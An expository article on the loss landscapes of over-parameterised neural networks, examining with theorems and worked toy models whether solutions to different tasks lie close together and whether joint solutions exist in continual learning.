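# Loss landscapes of over-parameterised networks and whether solutions to different tasks lie close together

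## The claim that solutions to different tasks lie close together

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network's outputs match a set of examples. Large networks have billions of weights, often far more than the examples determine, so a vast range of settings fits the same examples almost perfectly. Some researchers conclude that, with so many ways to solve a new task, one of them probably lies close to the setting that already solves an old task, and the network can therefore learn the new task without losing the old one. Few people dispute that many solutions exist, but whether this conclusion follows is harder to settle, partly because it combines several claims.

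### A small network and its solutions

Most of the ideas fit a network small enough to write on one line. It takes in a number x, feeds it to ten hidden units (the intermediate calculations between input and output), and returns

f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + a₁₀ tanh(b₁₀x + c₁₀)

where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, studies networks of exactly this form. Each hidden unit has three weights, a, b and c, and the constant d makes one more, so this network has 31. One setting of the weights is a point in a 31-dimensional space, and the distance between two settings is the ordinary straight-line distance.

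A task here means a training set together with a loss function, a formula that scores how badly the network fits the set. Let task A consist of five examples, each an input x with a desired output y, its label. A common loss is half the sum of the squared errors,

L(w) = ½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

with w standing for all 31 weights. The loss landscape is this quantity viewed as a function of w. Gradient descent, the usual training method, works out in which direction from the current point the loss rises fastest, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats. When the loss is near zero the network fits its examples almost perfectly; at exactly zero it interpolates them. A later task B may differ from A in its inputs, its labels or both. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, give the example of a pedestrian detector that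 engineers train by driving a car around one country and then another. The job stays the same, but the streets do not.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, treat fitting the training data as solving a system of equations, with one equation per output for each example. A network is over-parameterised when it has more weights than equations. Barring special coincidences, such a network has exact solutions, which form a continuous surface whose dimension is the number of weights minus the number of equations. Task A imposes five equations on 31 weights, so its solutions form a 26-dimensional surface and none is isolated.

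Networks with billions of weights, however, are often trained on datasets that impose a comparable number of constraints, and Liu and colleagues point out that there may then be no weight setting that interpolates the data. So it helps to define a task's solution set as all the weight settings at which the training loss is zero or below a small stated value. *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) allows for such a threshold, and the choice of threshold matters.

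### The original statement and what it rested on

A well-known source of the claim is *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016). Forgetting is the rise in loss, or fall in accuracy, on an old task after training on a new one. The paper's method is meant to reduce forgetting by discouraging changes to the weights that matter most for the old task. This can only work if the new task has a solution that respects the restriction. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected one because "over-parameterization makes it likely that there is a solution for task B" close to the solution already found for task A.

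"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" (Kirkpatrick et al., 2017) claims that over-parameterisation makes it likely that a new task has a solution close to the one found for a previous task. The paper offers this claim as motivation for its method, but does not prove it or quantify "likely" or "close". In support, it notes that many weight settings give the same performance, citing Nielsen (1989) and Sussmann (1992).

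Sussmann's result concerns networks like the small one above, and it gives the claim little support. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, leaves the sum unchanged. So does reversing the signs of a, b and c in one unit, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) and the two minus signs cancel. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, count the equivalent settings that these two changes generate, which number 2^H × H! for H hidden units, or 3.7 billion for ten. Sussmann showed that there are no others, provided that no hidden unit is superfluous. So for almost every setting of the small network, the settings that compute the same function are separate points, and nothing guarantees that any of them is near the original. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, showed that the copies of an optimum all lie on one sphere in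 weight space.

None of this brings a solution to B any closer, because all 3.7 billion copies compute the same function, and if one gets B wrong, they all do.

The 26-dimensional surface is much better support, because it includes functions that agree on A's five inputs and differ elsewhere, and a second task could use that freedom. However, the dimension count can overstate how much the functions vary. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, attribute a significant part of the redundancy in modern networks to transformations that leave the function unchanged. For example, ReLU units pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes no output. This gives a continuous family of solutions that all compute the same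 function. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) starts from the question of how much real variety the low-loss region around a trained network contains, as opposed to minor variants of one mechanism.

### Four claims in one

The hopeful conclusion needs all of the following to be true:

1. Each task has many solutions.
2. Some solution of B lies near the solution that training found for A.
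3. Some single setting, a joint solution, solves both A and B.
4. Training on B alone, starting from the solution for A, ends at a joint solution.

In their sentence, Kirkpatrick and colleagues claim only that a solution to B exists near the solution to A. Their sketch of weight space goes further by showing the low-error regions for A and B overlapping. It also shows plain gradient descent on B moving the weights out of A's region, so they clearly did not expect ordinary training to find the overlap, which is why they invented a method.

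A nearby solution of B need not be a joint solution. Suppose B has the same five inputs as A, with every label 0.01 higher. Raising d by 0.01 then turns a solution of A into a solution of B, so the two solutions are 0.01 apart. No setting solves both tasks exactly, because the network cannot return two different outputs for one input. But raising d by 0.005 instead leaves a loss of about 0.00006 on each task, so the two tasks do have a joint solution if a loss below 0.001 counts as solved.

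Theorists have mostly assumed that joint solutions exist. Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, explicitly assume that all tasks share a best setting, and note that without one, learning in sequence without forgetting is infeasible. They add that checking whether solution sets meet is NP-hard in general, so no known method is efficient in every case. Evron and colleagues assume that one linear model fits every task, and call this reasonable for highly over-parameterised models. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) extends the assumption to tasks not yet seen, and places the overlap inside the low-loss region around the first task's solution. By contrast, *The Effect of Architecture During Continual Learning* (2026) argues that the more the tasks differ, the more likely it is that their solution sets have no point in common. Whether solution sets meet was still an open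 question in October 2026, when *Effect of Spherical Parameter Space on Number of Non-Forgetting Tasks* (2026) treated it as the central one in the field.

Closeness matters for transfer because one task's data can be useful for another when their optimal parameters are close, as *Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning* (2024) shows. Better training could in principle prevent forgetting if a single set of parameters solves both tasks, but no training procedure for that network can prevent it otherwise.

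### Two planes in three dimensions

Even a model with three weights can have a joint solution that ordinary training does not find. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and each task has a single example. Task A has input (1, 0, 0) and label 1, and task B has input (0.6, 0.8, 0) and label 0. The solutions to A form the plane w₁ = 1, and the solutions to B form the plane 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 0. The planes intersect in the line w₁ = 1, w₂ = −0.75, and every point on that line solves both tasks.

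Training starts at (0, 0, 10). Gradient descent on A changes only w₁, because A's input is zero everywhere else, and it stops at (1, 0, 10). Each step of training on B is then a multiple of B's input, so w₁ and w₂ fall in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8 until the weights reach B's plane. Evron and colleagues use the general form of this fact, that gradient descent in a linear model ends at the solution of the current task nearest to where it started.

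| Weight setting | Distance from A's solution | Output on A's example (label 1) | Output on B's example (label 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After A: (1, 0, 10) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| After B alone: (0.64, −0.48, 10) | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Nearest joint solution: (1, −0.75, 10) | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |

Each task has a plane of solutions. B has one nearby, and a solution to both tasks lies only slightly further away. Training on B alone still misses the joint solution, because nothing in B's data shows that A depends on w₁. If B's input had been (0, 1, 0), training on B would have left w₁ unchanged and preserved performance on A. The outcome therefore depends on how the two tasks' inputs are oriented as well as on how many spare weights there are.

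One way to reach the line is to train on A and then B again, which raises the output on A's example from 0.64 to 0.87 by the end of the second round. Further rounds bring it closer to 1. Peng and colleagues instead describe an ideal learner that keeps the whole of A's plane, rather than one point on it, and searches that plane for B's solutions. The first method needs A's data, and the second needs a record of A's solution set.

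The picture is exact for linear models and a good approximation for very wide networks in the lazy regime, where the weights barely move during training. In other networks the solution sets are generally curved, as Liu and colleagues stress, and the nearest-point rule may not hold.

### What counts as close

A distance of 0.6 is large for a weight vector of length 1 and small for one of length 10, so people often report relative distance, which is the distance divided by the length of the weight vector. By that measure, training on B moved the weights by about 6 percent. But the third weight plays no part in either task. If it started at 1,000 instead of 10, the relative distance would shrink to 0.06 percent, while the output on A's example would still drop from 1 to 0.64. The opposite happens in the small tanh network, where reversing the signs of all the weights in all ten hidden units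 moves the weights by nearly twice their own length without changing any output.

So one also needs to know how much the outputs change, and on which inputs. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, ran into this with real networks. They trained on sequences of image-classification tasks, either one task at a time or adding each new task to the earlier ones. After five tasks, the network that had trained one task at a time lay closer to the first task's solution than the jointly trained network did, and yet it had forgotten much more of the first task. Their explanation starts from an approximation for the rise in A's loss after a small move Δw away from A's solution,

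rise in loss ≈ ½ Δwᵀ H Δw ≤ ½ λ ‖Δw‖²

where H is the matrix of the loss's curvatures at that solution and λ is the largest of them. Distance alone gives only the upper limit on the right. The actual rise depends on whether the move runs along steep directions or flat ones. In the three-weight model, A's loss is curved along w₁ and perfectly flat along w₂ and w₃. The move of 0.6 goes partly along w₁ and raises A's loss by 0.065; the longer move of 0.75 to the joint solution runs entirely along w₂ and costs nothing.

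People sometimes treat the claim that two solution sets meet as if it meant that they nearly coincide, which is a far stronger claim. The sets meet if they share a single point. If they nearly coincided, almost any solution of A would come close to solving B before any training on B. The two planes meet without coinciding, since (1, 5, 10) solves A perfectly but gives 4.6 on B's example, where the label is 0. The counting argument leads to a similar conclusion for the tanh network. If B has five examples at new inputs, the two tasks together impose ten equations, which leaves a joint solution set of 21 dimensions inside A's 26. There are therefore plenty of joint solutions, but a setting picked at random from A's solution set would almost surely not be one of them. The 2016 claim is different again, because it concerns the surroundings of one particular solution. So does the related claim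 in *Neural Thickets* (2026), which measures how densely improvements on various tasks fill the neighbourhood of a large pretrained model.

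## Theorems on the size of a task's solution set and its overlap with another's

The subtraction that gave the small tanh network a 26-dimensional solution set works for networks of any size. Cooper (2018) proved a general version in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*. The theorem supports the first of the four claims, that each task has many solutions. Applied to the pooled data of two tasks, it also bears on the third claim, that one setting of the weights solves both. It does not show how far apart the solutions are.

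### One equation for each output

Let a network have p weights, and let a task have n examples with b outputs each. A solution must make the error (the network's output minus the label) zero for every output of every example, which gives bn equations. Each equation normally restricts the weights to a surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space, and a solution lies on all bn surfaces. If the surfaces cross cleanly, each one removes one dimension, so the solution set has p − bn dimensions.

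Most of the proof goes into justifying the word "normally". The count can fail even in a toy model with two weights, output (w₁² + w₂²)x and one training example with x = 1. If the label is 1, the solutions form a circle, which has dimension 2 − 1 = 1, as the count predicts. If the label is 0, the only solution is (0, 0), which has dimension 0. If the label is −1, there is no solution, because a sum of squares cannot be negative.

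Cooper deals with cases like the label 0 by applying Sard's theorem, a result about smooth maps, to the map from a weight setting to its list of errors. The theorem implies that for almost every choice of labels, the equations constrain the weights in independent directions at every solution. The zero-loss set is then either empty or a smooth surface of dimension exactly p − bn. If the actual labels are one of the rare exceptions, an arbitrarily small change to them is enough to give this result. In the toy model, changing the label from 0 to 0.01 gives a circle of radius 0.1, and changing it to −0.01 leaves no solutions. Mathematicians call a property generic when it holds outside such rare exceptions.

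Cooper's argument applies to any architecture whose outputs vary smoothly with the weights. This includes tanh networks but, strictly speaking, not ReLU networks, because a ReLU unit has a corner at zero. Cooper uses the squared loss, but the argument also covers the sum of absolute errors, which is zero at the same weight settings.

The theorem comes with a result that, at a solution where the surfaces cross cleanly, the loss curves upward in bn directions and has zero curvature in the other p − bn. With 1,000,000 weights and 10,000 single-output examples, there are 10,000 curved directions and 990,000 flat ones. This is probably the best reason for optimism about a second task, which would have 990,000 directions to move in and only 10,000 equations to satisfy. But the directions are flat only for small moves, and the second task's equations may depend on them only weakly.

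### When a solution exists

The toy model with label −1 has no solution, and no small change to the data gives it one, so having more weights than equations does not guarantee a solution. Cooper proved that solutions exist for networks whose last hidden layer has at least n units and whose activation function is a smoothed ReLU that is zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones.

The construction starts with a direction in input space along which the n examples all have different positions, numbered in order. Each hidden unit has a threshold just below one example, so example 1 switches on only unit 1, example 2 switches on units 1 and 2, and so on. The output weights are then chosen one at a time. The first makes example 1 correct, the second corrects example 2 without changing the output for example 1, and so on. The resulting network fits every label, but only by reducing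 each input to a single number and memorising the labels, so a solution in this sense may be useless on new inputs.

A width of n is also far more than the task needs, as Cooper (2020) expected in *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks* and later theorems confirm. Madden and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations*, showed that a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of m units can fit at least md/2 generic single-output examples, rounded down. The network has md + 2m weights, so this is within a factor of about two of the best possible. For networks with two or more hidden layers, Madden (2024), in *Interpolation with deep neural networks with non-polynomial activations*, showed that about √(2bn) neurons are necessary and about twice as many are sufficient when n is large. The sufficiency result holds for tanh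 and most other common activations, but not for ReLU. For 20,000 single-output examples and inputs with few coordinates, about 200 neurons are necessary and about 400 are sufficient, whereas Cooper's construction needs 20,000 in the last hidden layer alone.

### Pooling two tasks

A joint solution fits the examples of both tasks, so the theorem applies to the pooled data as if they were one task. If a network has 1,000,000 weights and each task has 10,000 single-output examples, each solution set has dimension 990,000. The pooled data impose 20,000 equations, so if the two sets meet generically, they meet in a set of dimension 980,000. A tanh network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units has slightly more than 1,000,000 weights, which is far enough above Madden's threshold that generic data are certain to have a joint solution.

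Almost none of A's solutions also solve B, as with the tanh network, although the figures of 98 and 99 percent might suggest that most do. The set of joint solutions has 10,000 fewer dimensions than A's solution set and so takes up none of its volume, just as a line drawn on a sheet of paper has one dimension fewer than the sheet and no area.

The count also limits how many tasks the network can fit. Each new task of the same size uses up another 10,000 dimensions, so after 100 tasks there are as many equations as weights. With ten outputs per example, this happens after ten tasks. Madden uses Sard's theorem to show that when a smooth network has fewer weights than equations, the label sets it can fit have zero volume among all possible label sets, whatever the inputs are.

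### Where the overlap fails

The simplest obstacle is the contradiction described earlier, in which the same input has two different labels, so subtracting one equation from the other gives an impossibility such as 0 = 1. Liao and Poggio (2017) gave an earlier version of the counting argument, for networks with polynomial activations, in *Theory of Deep Learning II*. For those networks, a contradiction of this kind is the only obstacle if the weights can be complex numbers. With real weights there are other obstacles, as the toy model with label −1 shows.

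The generic answer can also be wrong when two real datasets share examples. If A and B contain the same input with the same label, the second equation is redundant, and the joint solution set is larger than the count predicts. But the "arbitrarily small change" that the theorem permits would give the two copies slightly different labels, and then no joint solution would exist. A tolerance for small errors therefore matters in such cases.

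The capacity limit applies to arbitrary labels, but may not apply to real labels if they have enough structure. If a small network produced the labels, a larger network of the same kind can fit any number of them, because some setting of its weights reproduces the small network.

High-dimensional solution sets can also be far apart. For example, a linear model with a million weights could be trained on task A or task B, each of which has one example with label 1. The first input coordinate is 1 in A's example and 0.01 in B's, and all other coordinates are 0. A requires w₁ = 1 and B requires w₁ = 100, so the solution sets are parallel hyperplanes of dimension 999,999 that lie 99 apart. Adding weights whose input coordinates are 0 in both examples would raise the dimensions but leave the distance unchanged.

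If B's input also has 0.0001 in its second coordinate, the planes are no longer parallel and, by the usual count, meet in a set of dimension 999,998. If training on A ended at w₁ = 1 with every other weight zero, the nearest solution to B is still about 99 away, but the nearest joint solution has w₂ = 9,900, which is a hundred times further. The overlap would have the same dimension if it passed close to the starting point, so separate theorems are needed for distance. Those for wide networks rely on assumptions about the starting weights that the dimension count does not require.

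### Cross-entropy and near-zero loss

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, never reaches zero at any finite setting of the weights. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the label times the network's output and is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. The loss is 0.69 at z = 0 and 0.000045 at z = 10, and it keeps shrinking as z grows. The set of weights with exactly zero loss is therefore empty for every classification task trained with cross-entropy, so Cooper's count does not apply.

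If a task only requires the weights to classify every example correctly, each example contributes an inequality instead of an equation. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) describes this case for linear classifiers. Each example confines the weights to one side of a plane, a task's solution set is the region that remains, and the joint solutions to two tasks are the overlap of their regions. Inequalities can shrink a region or empty it, but unlike equations they do not normally lower its dimension. For example, a classifier with a single weight w and output wx is correct on a billion positive inputs, all labelled +1, for any w above zero. So a network may solve far more classification tasks than counting equations would suggest, if the labels follow a pattern it can express.

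*Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. For a three-layer ReLU network without added constants, the power is 3. Suppose this three-layer network classifies every example correctly, but with z as low as 0.01. Multiplying its weights by 10 raises that z to 10, and the loss falls almost to zero without any change in the classifications. So in a homogeneous network, two tasks have a joint solution at every positive loss threshold if a single setting of the weights classifies all their examples correctly. However, scaling the weights by 10 moves them a distance of nine times their original length.

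Schliserman and colleagues assume that such a setting exists, which they call a much milder assumption for deep networks than for linear ones, since sufficiently expressive networks can fit finite datasets. They then analyse training with a very weak penalty for moving away from the previous weights. After rescaling, each round of training takes the weights to the nearest setting at which every z in the current task is at least 1. In deep networks, the settings that meet this condition need not form a convex region, so a straight line between two solutions can leave the region. Even when the regions for different tasks overlap, training may not reach the overlap, and a model with four weights and two tasks can forget catastrophically.

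Allowing any positive squared loss also changes the dimension of the solution set. Liao and Poggio note that in classification zero error implies a margin, so the solution region is flat in every dimension. Similarly, the settings with squared loss below 0.001, if there are any, form a region of the full dimension p, a thickened version of the zero-loss surface. Along a direction with curvature λ, this region extends about √(0.002/λ) to either side, which is 0.014 for a curvature of 10 and 1.4 for a curvature of 0.001.

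When the solution sets are full-dimensional regions, their overlap can be measured by volume, and it can still be a tiny part of each region. For illustration, suppose that 99 percent of A's solutions satisfy any given one of B's 10,000 examples within the tolerance, and that the examples are independent. The fraction that satisfies all of them is 0.99 to the power 10,000, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴. Real examples are far from independent, so the fraction could be much larger. The tolerance can also allow tasks with slightly contradictory labels to share solutions, as it did for the pair 0.01 apart. Peng and colleagues mention relaxing their assumption in this way, but do not pursue it.

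### What swapping and duplicating neurons adds

Swapping hidden units gives separate copies of a solution, as in the small tanh network. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) showed in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that one spare unit per hidden layer connects these copies.

If the narrowest network that can fit a task has one hidden layer of r units, and its solution is unique apart from the order of the units, then it has r! isolated solutions. In a network with one more unit, the spare unit can have an outgoing weight of zero and any incoming weights, or it can copy an existing unit's incoming weights and split that unit's outgoing weight with it in any proportion. While the spare unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can change to match unit 1's. Unit 1's outgoing weight can then shift to the spare unit until unit 1 becomes the spare.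 Repeating this with other units reaches every ordering without changing the network's output.

Şimşek and colleagues count the flat pieces that make up the connected set. Going from two units to three gives 12 pieces, and going from three to four gives 60, of which 24 contain an idle unit and 36 a duplicated one. With h spare units, each piece has dimension at least h. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) reports a similar change in a simple ReLU network trained on labels from another network of the same form. When the two networks have equal widths, the solutions are isolated, one for each ordering of the units, but adding one unit produces a continuous family of solutions.

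These extra solutions add dimensions to the solution set, but they all compute the same function, so they give a second task no more freedom than the swapped copies did. Şimşek and colleagues also proved that, under a technical condition on the activation, there are no other solutions when the training data cover the whole input space. They trained 50 networks of ten hidden units on labels from a network with four. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶, and each of their 500 hidden units was either a copy of one of the original four or part of a group whose contributions cancelled out.

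A finite dataset can have this effect too, even when the network has more weights than examples. *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (Luo, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) analyses a network with output a₁e^(w₁·x) + a₂e^(w₂·x), where x has two coordinates, so the network has six weights. The labels come from a network with one such unit. Four examples leave 6 − 4 = 2 dimensions by Cooper's count, and the solutions do include two-dimensional families. In two of these families, one unit reproduces the labels and the other has outgoing weight zero, which leaves its two incoming weights free. The paper shows that once there are four suitable examples, these two families are separated from all solutions that compute a different function.

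Suppose training on a second task, B, starts from a typical point in one of those families. Counting spare weights gives two free dimensions, but moving along them does not change the network's output. If B needs a different function, there is no exact joint solution nearby, although there may be one elsewhere. Neither dimension helps fit B, so the number of spare weights overstates the useful freedom. How much it overstates it in a large trained network depends on the data, and most of the spare dimensions there may change the output on new inputs.

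### Dissimilar tasks in a fixed architecture

The counting argument seems to conflict with *The Effect of Architecture During Continual Learning* (January 2026), which argues that dissimilar tasks may have no common solution unless the network's architecture changes. Its example uses images of the digits 0 and 1. One ball in weight space contains the settings with cross-entropy below 1 on the first digit, another contains those with cross-entropy below 1 on the second, and any joint solutions lie where the balls overlap.

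The balls depend on an illustrative assumption that each loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction around a single lowest point. This does not hold in an over-parameterised landscape, where Cooper finds p − bn flat directions at a solution. Safran and colleagues found that the loss was strongly convex around the solutions when their network had exactly as many units as it needed, but with any additional unit it was not even locally convex near a typical solution.

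With finite training sets, one setting of the weights can be perfect for two tasks that are not equivalent, although the paper also argues that this is impossible. The three-weight model has a line of such settings, and Madden's theorem guarantees that they exist for generic pooled data in a sufficiently large network.

But the paper's formal loss measures the difference between the network and a target function over the whole input domain, not just on a finite training set. The paper allows samples as a practical substitute. Matching the target over the whole domain amounts to satisfying infinitely many equations, so no finite number of weights can outnumber them.

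For exact solutions over whole regions, the pessimistic conclusion is stronger than the one the paper draws. Suppose A's inputs fill one region and B's fill another, with no overlap, and that each target is a function some tanh network can compute. If two tanh networks agree throughout a region, however small, they agree everywhere. A network that matches A's target exactly on A's region therefore has its outputs on B's region already fixed, and however wide it is, it solves B only if the two targets agree there.

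Allowing a small error reverses this. If the two regions are bounded and a gap separates them, a wide enough network can come within any chosen error of both targets. The width required depends on the targets and the error allowed, so the paper's emphasis on architecture makes sense here. However, its theorems do not settle whether a particular network is wide enough. One shows that the accumulated loss changes little when successive tasks share most of their data, but not that this loss is low. Another states that a new architecture can reduce the change in loss, but its proof only lowers an upper bound on that change. The paper acknowledges that dissimilar tasks may or may not produce dissimilar losses.

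Both arguments imply that a long enough sequence of unrelated tasks exhausts the capacity of a fixed-size network. For two finite training sets well within capacity, counting weights and examples is enough to determine whether a joint solution exists. Whether one network can perform both tasks on new inputs also depends on how well a single function of that architecture can approximate both targets, and the counts don't determine that.

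## Theorems on how far a wide network must move to fit a new task

Counting dimensions does not determine how far task B's solutions lie from the weights produced by training on task A. That distance is easy to calculate for a linear model, and under some conditions a very wide network behaves almost exactly like one. For such networks, theorems show that a solution to B lies close to the weights trained on A, relative to the length of the weight vector. The same calculation gives the effect on task A of moving to that solution, and this effect need not shrink as the network gets wider.

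### Treating a network as a linear model

Let w be the current weights and f(w) the list of the network's outputs on some examples. The Jacobian J is a matrix with one row per output and one column per weight, and each entry is the sensitivity of that output to that weight. For a small change Δ in the weights,

f(w + Δ) ≈ f(w) + JΔ

The output of any smooth network is approximately linear in the change in its weights if that change is small enough. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls training lazy when this approximation still holds for a change large enough to fit the training data.

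Chizat and colleagues attribute laziness to the scale of the outputs rather than the number of weights, so even a model with one weight can be lazy. Suppose the output is α(w² − 1), training starts at w = 1, where the output is 0, and the label is 1. The linear approximation puts the solution at a distance of 1/(2α), while the exact distance is √(1 + 1/α) − 1. For α = 1 these are 0.5 and 0.414, and for α = 100 they are 0.005 and 0.00499. When α is large, a tiny change in the weight corrects the output, and the output's sensitivity to the weight hardly changes over such a short distance. Their general criterion for laziness is that the size of the error times the second derivative of the outputs, divided by the square of the first derivative, should be far below 1. In this example, this quantity equals 1/(2α).

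Width has the same effect under a common way of scaling networks. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, study networks whose weights start as independent random numbers with variance 1 and whose layers each divide their incoming sums by the square root of the previous layer's width. The neural tangent kernel is the matrix K = JJᵀ, whose entry for two examples measures how much a gradient step on one changes the output on the other. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the hidden layers widen, K approaches a limit that depends on the architecture and the inputs but not on the random initial weights, and that K stays at this limit throughout training. Each hidden unit changes less as the network widens, but there are more units, and together they still change the outputs enough to fit the data.

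### The smallest step that fits task B

Suppose training on A has ended at the weights w_A. Let J_B be the Jacobian on B's examples at that point, and let e_B be the list of errors on B, each a label minus an output. In the linear approximation, a step Δ fits B if J_BΔ = e_B. When there are more weights than equations, many steps do this, and the shortest is

Δ = J_Bᵀ K_BB⁻¹ e_B, where K_BB = J_B J_Bᵀ

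The matrix J_Bᵀ K_BB⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of J_B. By the nearest-point rule described earlier, gradient descent on B ends at the same point in the linear model. The length of the step satisfies

‖e_B‖ / σ_max ≤ ‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖e_B‖ / σ_min

where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values of J_B, which measure how strongly B's outputs respond to the most and least effective of the useful directions. In the three-weight model from earlier, J_B is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has the single singular value 1. The error on B after training on A is −0.6, so the distance is 0.6. In the million-weight model with an input of 0.01, the error is 0.99 and the singular value 0.01, which gives the distance of 99.

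The squared loss is half of ‖e_B‖², so the distance is at most √(2 × loss on B) / σ_min. So if the old solution has a low loss on B, there is a solution to B nearby, unless σ_min is very small. For example, if the loss is 0.005 and σ_min is 1, there is a solution within a distance of 0.1 of the old one.

If training on A has not helped with B, the errors are of order 1 on each of B's n examples, and ‖e_B‖ is about √n. The limiting kernel does not depend on width, so neither does σ_min, and if σ_min is about 1, the step has length at most about √n. The p weights started with typical size 1, so the weight vector has length about √p, and the relative distance is at most about √(n/p). With 100 examples, the step is at most about 10 at either of two widths, while the weight vector has length 100 for a network of 10,000 weights and 1,000 for one of 1,000,000, so the bound on the relative distance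 falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. The ratio n/p is also the fraction of dimensions that B's equations remove from the solution set, so the estimate stops being small as the number of equations approaches the number of weights.

Setting σ_min to 1 is a convenience. Suppose B has two nearly identical inputs, with kernel entries of 1 for each input with itself and 0.99 between them. If both errors are +1, a step of length 1.0 corrects them. If one is +1 and the other −1, the network's outputs on the two inputs must move in opposite directions, which takes a step of length 14.1. Labels that vary smoothly with the input therefore take a shorter step to fit than arbitrary ones, and the bound with σ_min covers the worst case.

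### A condition that guarantees a solution

The linear approximation predicts a solution but does not prove that the real network has one. Liu and colleagues prove it with a condition they call PL\*, a variant of one due to Polyak and Łojasiewicz. A loss L satisfies PL\* in a region if, for some fixed μ > 0,

‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ μ L(w)

at every point there. The gradient can then vanish only where the loss is zero, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a bad point inside the region. For the squared loss, the condition holds if the smallest eigenvalue of K, which is σ_min², is at least μ throughout the region.

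Let Λ be an upper limit on how much the outputs can change per unit of movement. If PL\* holds in a ball of radius 2Λ‖e‖/μ around the starting point, the ball contains an exact solution, and gradient descent with a small enough step size converges to one. This argument does not need K to be constant. For example, if a network passes its final sum through a non-linear function, its kernel generally changes during training, however wide the network is. Liu and colleagues show that such a network still satisfies PL\*, provided the slope of that function stays away from zero.

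The theorem for wide networks applies to a ball around the random starting weights, but training on B starts from w_A. This is a minor obstacle, because the ball can have any fixed radius if the network is wide enough. Training on A moves the weights by a distance that does not grow with width, so a large enough ball also contains w_A and the weights near it.

The width that the theorem requires is a more serious limitation. It grows as n × R^(6L+2), where R is the radius of the ball and L is the number of hidden layers. With errors of 1 on 100 examples and μ = 1, R is at least 20. For one hidden layer, that gives 100 × 20⁸, or about 2.6 trillion hidden units, ignoring constants and logarithms. Much narrower networks may have solutions just as close, since the theorem shows only that this width is sufficient. But it does not cover networks with 10,000 or 1,000,000 weights, so the figures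 of 10 percent and 1 percent rest on the linear approximation alone.

### What the step does to task A

The step that fits B also changes the outputs on A's examples, by J_AΔ. Substituting the formula for Δ gives

change in A's outputs = K_AB K_BB⁻¹ e_B, where K_AB = J_A J_Bᵀ

Each entry of the cross-task kernel K_AB measures how much a gradient step on one of B's examples changes the output on one of A's. If the network fitted A exactly before training on B, the rise in A's squared loss is half the squared length of the vector of changes in A's outputs. In the three-weight model, K_AB is 0.6, K_BB is 1 and e_B is −0.6, so A's output changes by −0.36, from 1 to 0.64.

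A linear model with random features shows why greater width need not reduce the effect of learning a new task B on an old task A. Let the output be (θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θ_pφ_p(x))/√p, where the weights θ have typical size 1 and each feature φ is +1 or −1. Each task has one example, and the model's output on B's is too low by 1. The smallest step that corrects this changes every weight by 1/√p, so it has length 1. Suppose the features of the two examples have the same sign for 75 percent of the weights. Changing each of those weights raises A's output by 1/p, and changing each of the others lowers it by 1/p, so A's output rises by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The step is about 10 percent of the length of the weight vector with 100 weights and 0.1 percent with 1,000,000, but A's output changes by 0.5 in both cases.

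In this model, widening the network lengthens the weight vector but leaves the length of the step unchanged, much as a third weight of 1,000 did in the three-weight model. Absorbing the factor 1/√p into the weights would make the absolute distance also shrink with width, but the curvature of A's loss would grow at the matching rate, and A's output would still change by 0.5.

The formulas of Jacot and colleagues give the limiting kernel for actual networks. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no bias terms, if A and B have one example each and their inputs have equal length, the kernel depends only on the angle between the two inputs. The table assumes infinite width, an error of 1 on B, and inputs scaled so that K_BB is 1. Under these assumptions, the nearest solution to B is at a distance of exactly 1.

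| Angle between the inputs | Change in A's output | Rise in A's loss | Distance to the nearest joint solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.80 | 0.32 | 1.67 |
| 60° | 0.47 | 0.11 | 1.13 |
| 90° | 0.16 | 0.013 | 1.01 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

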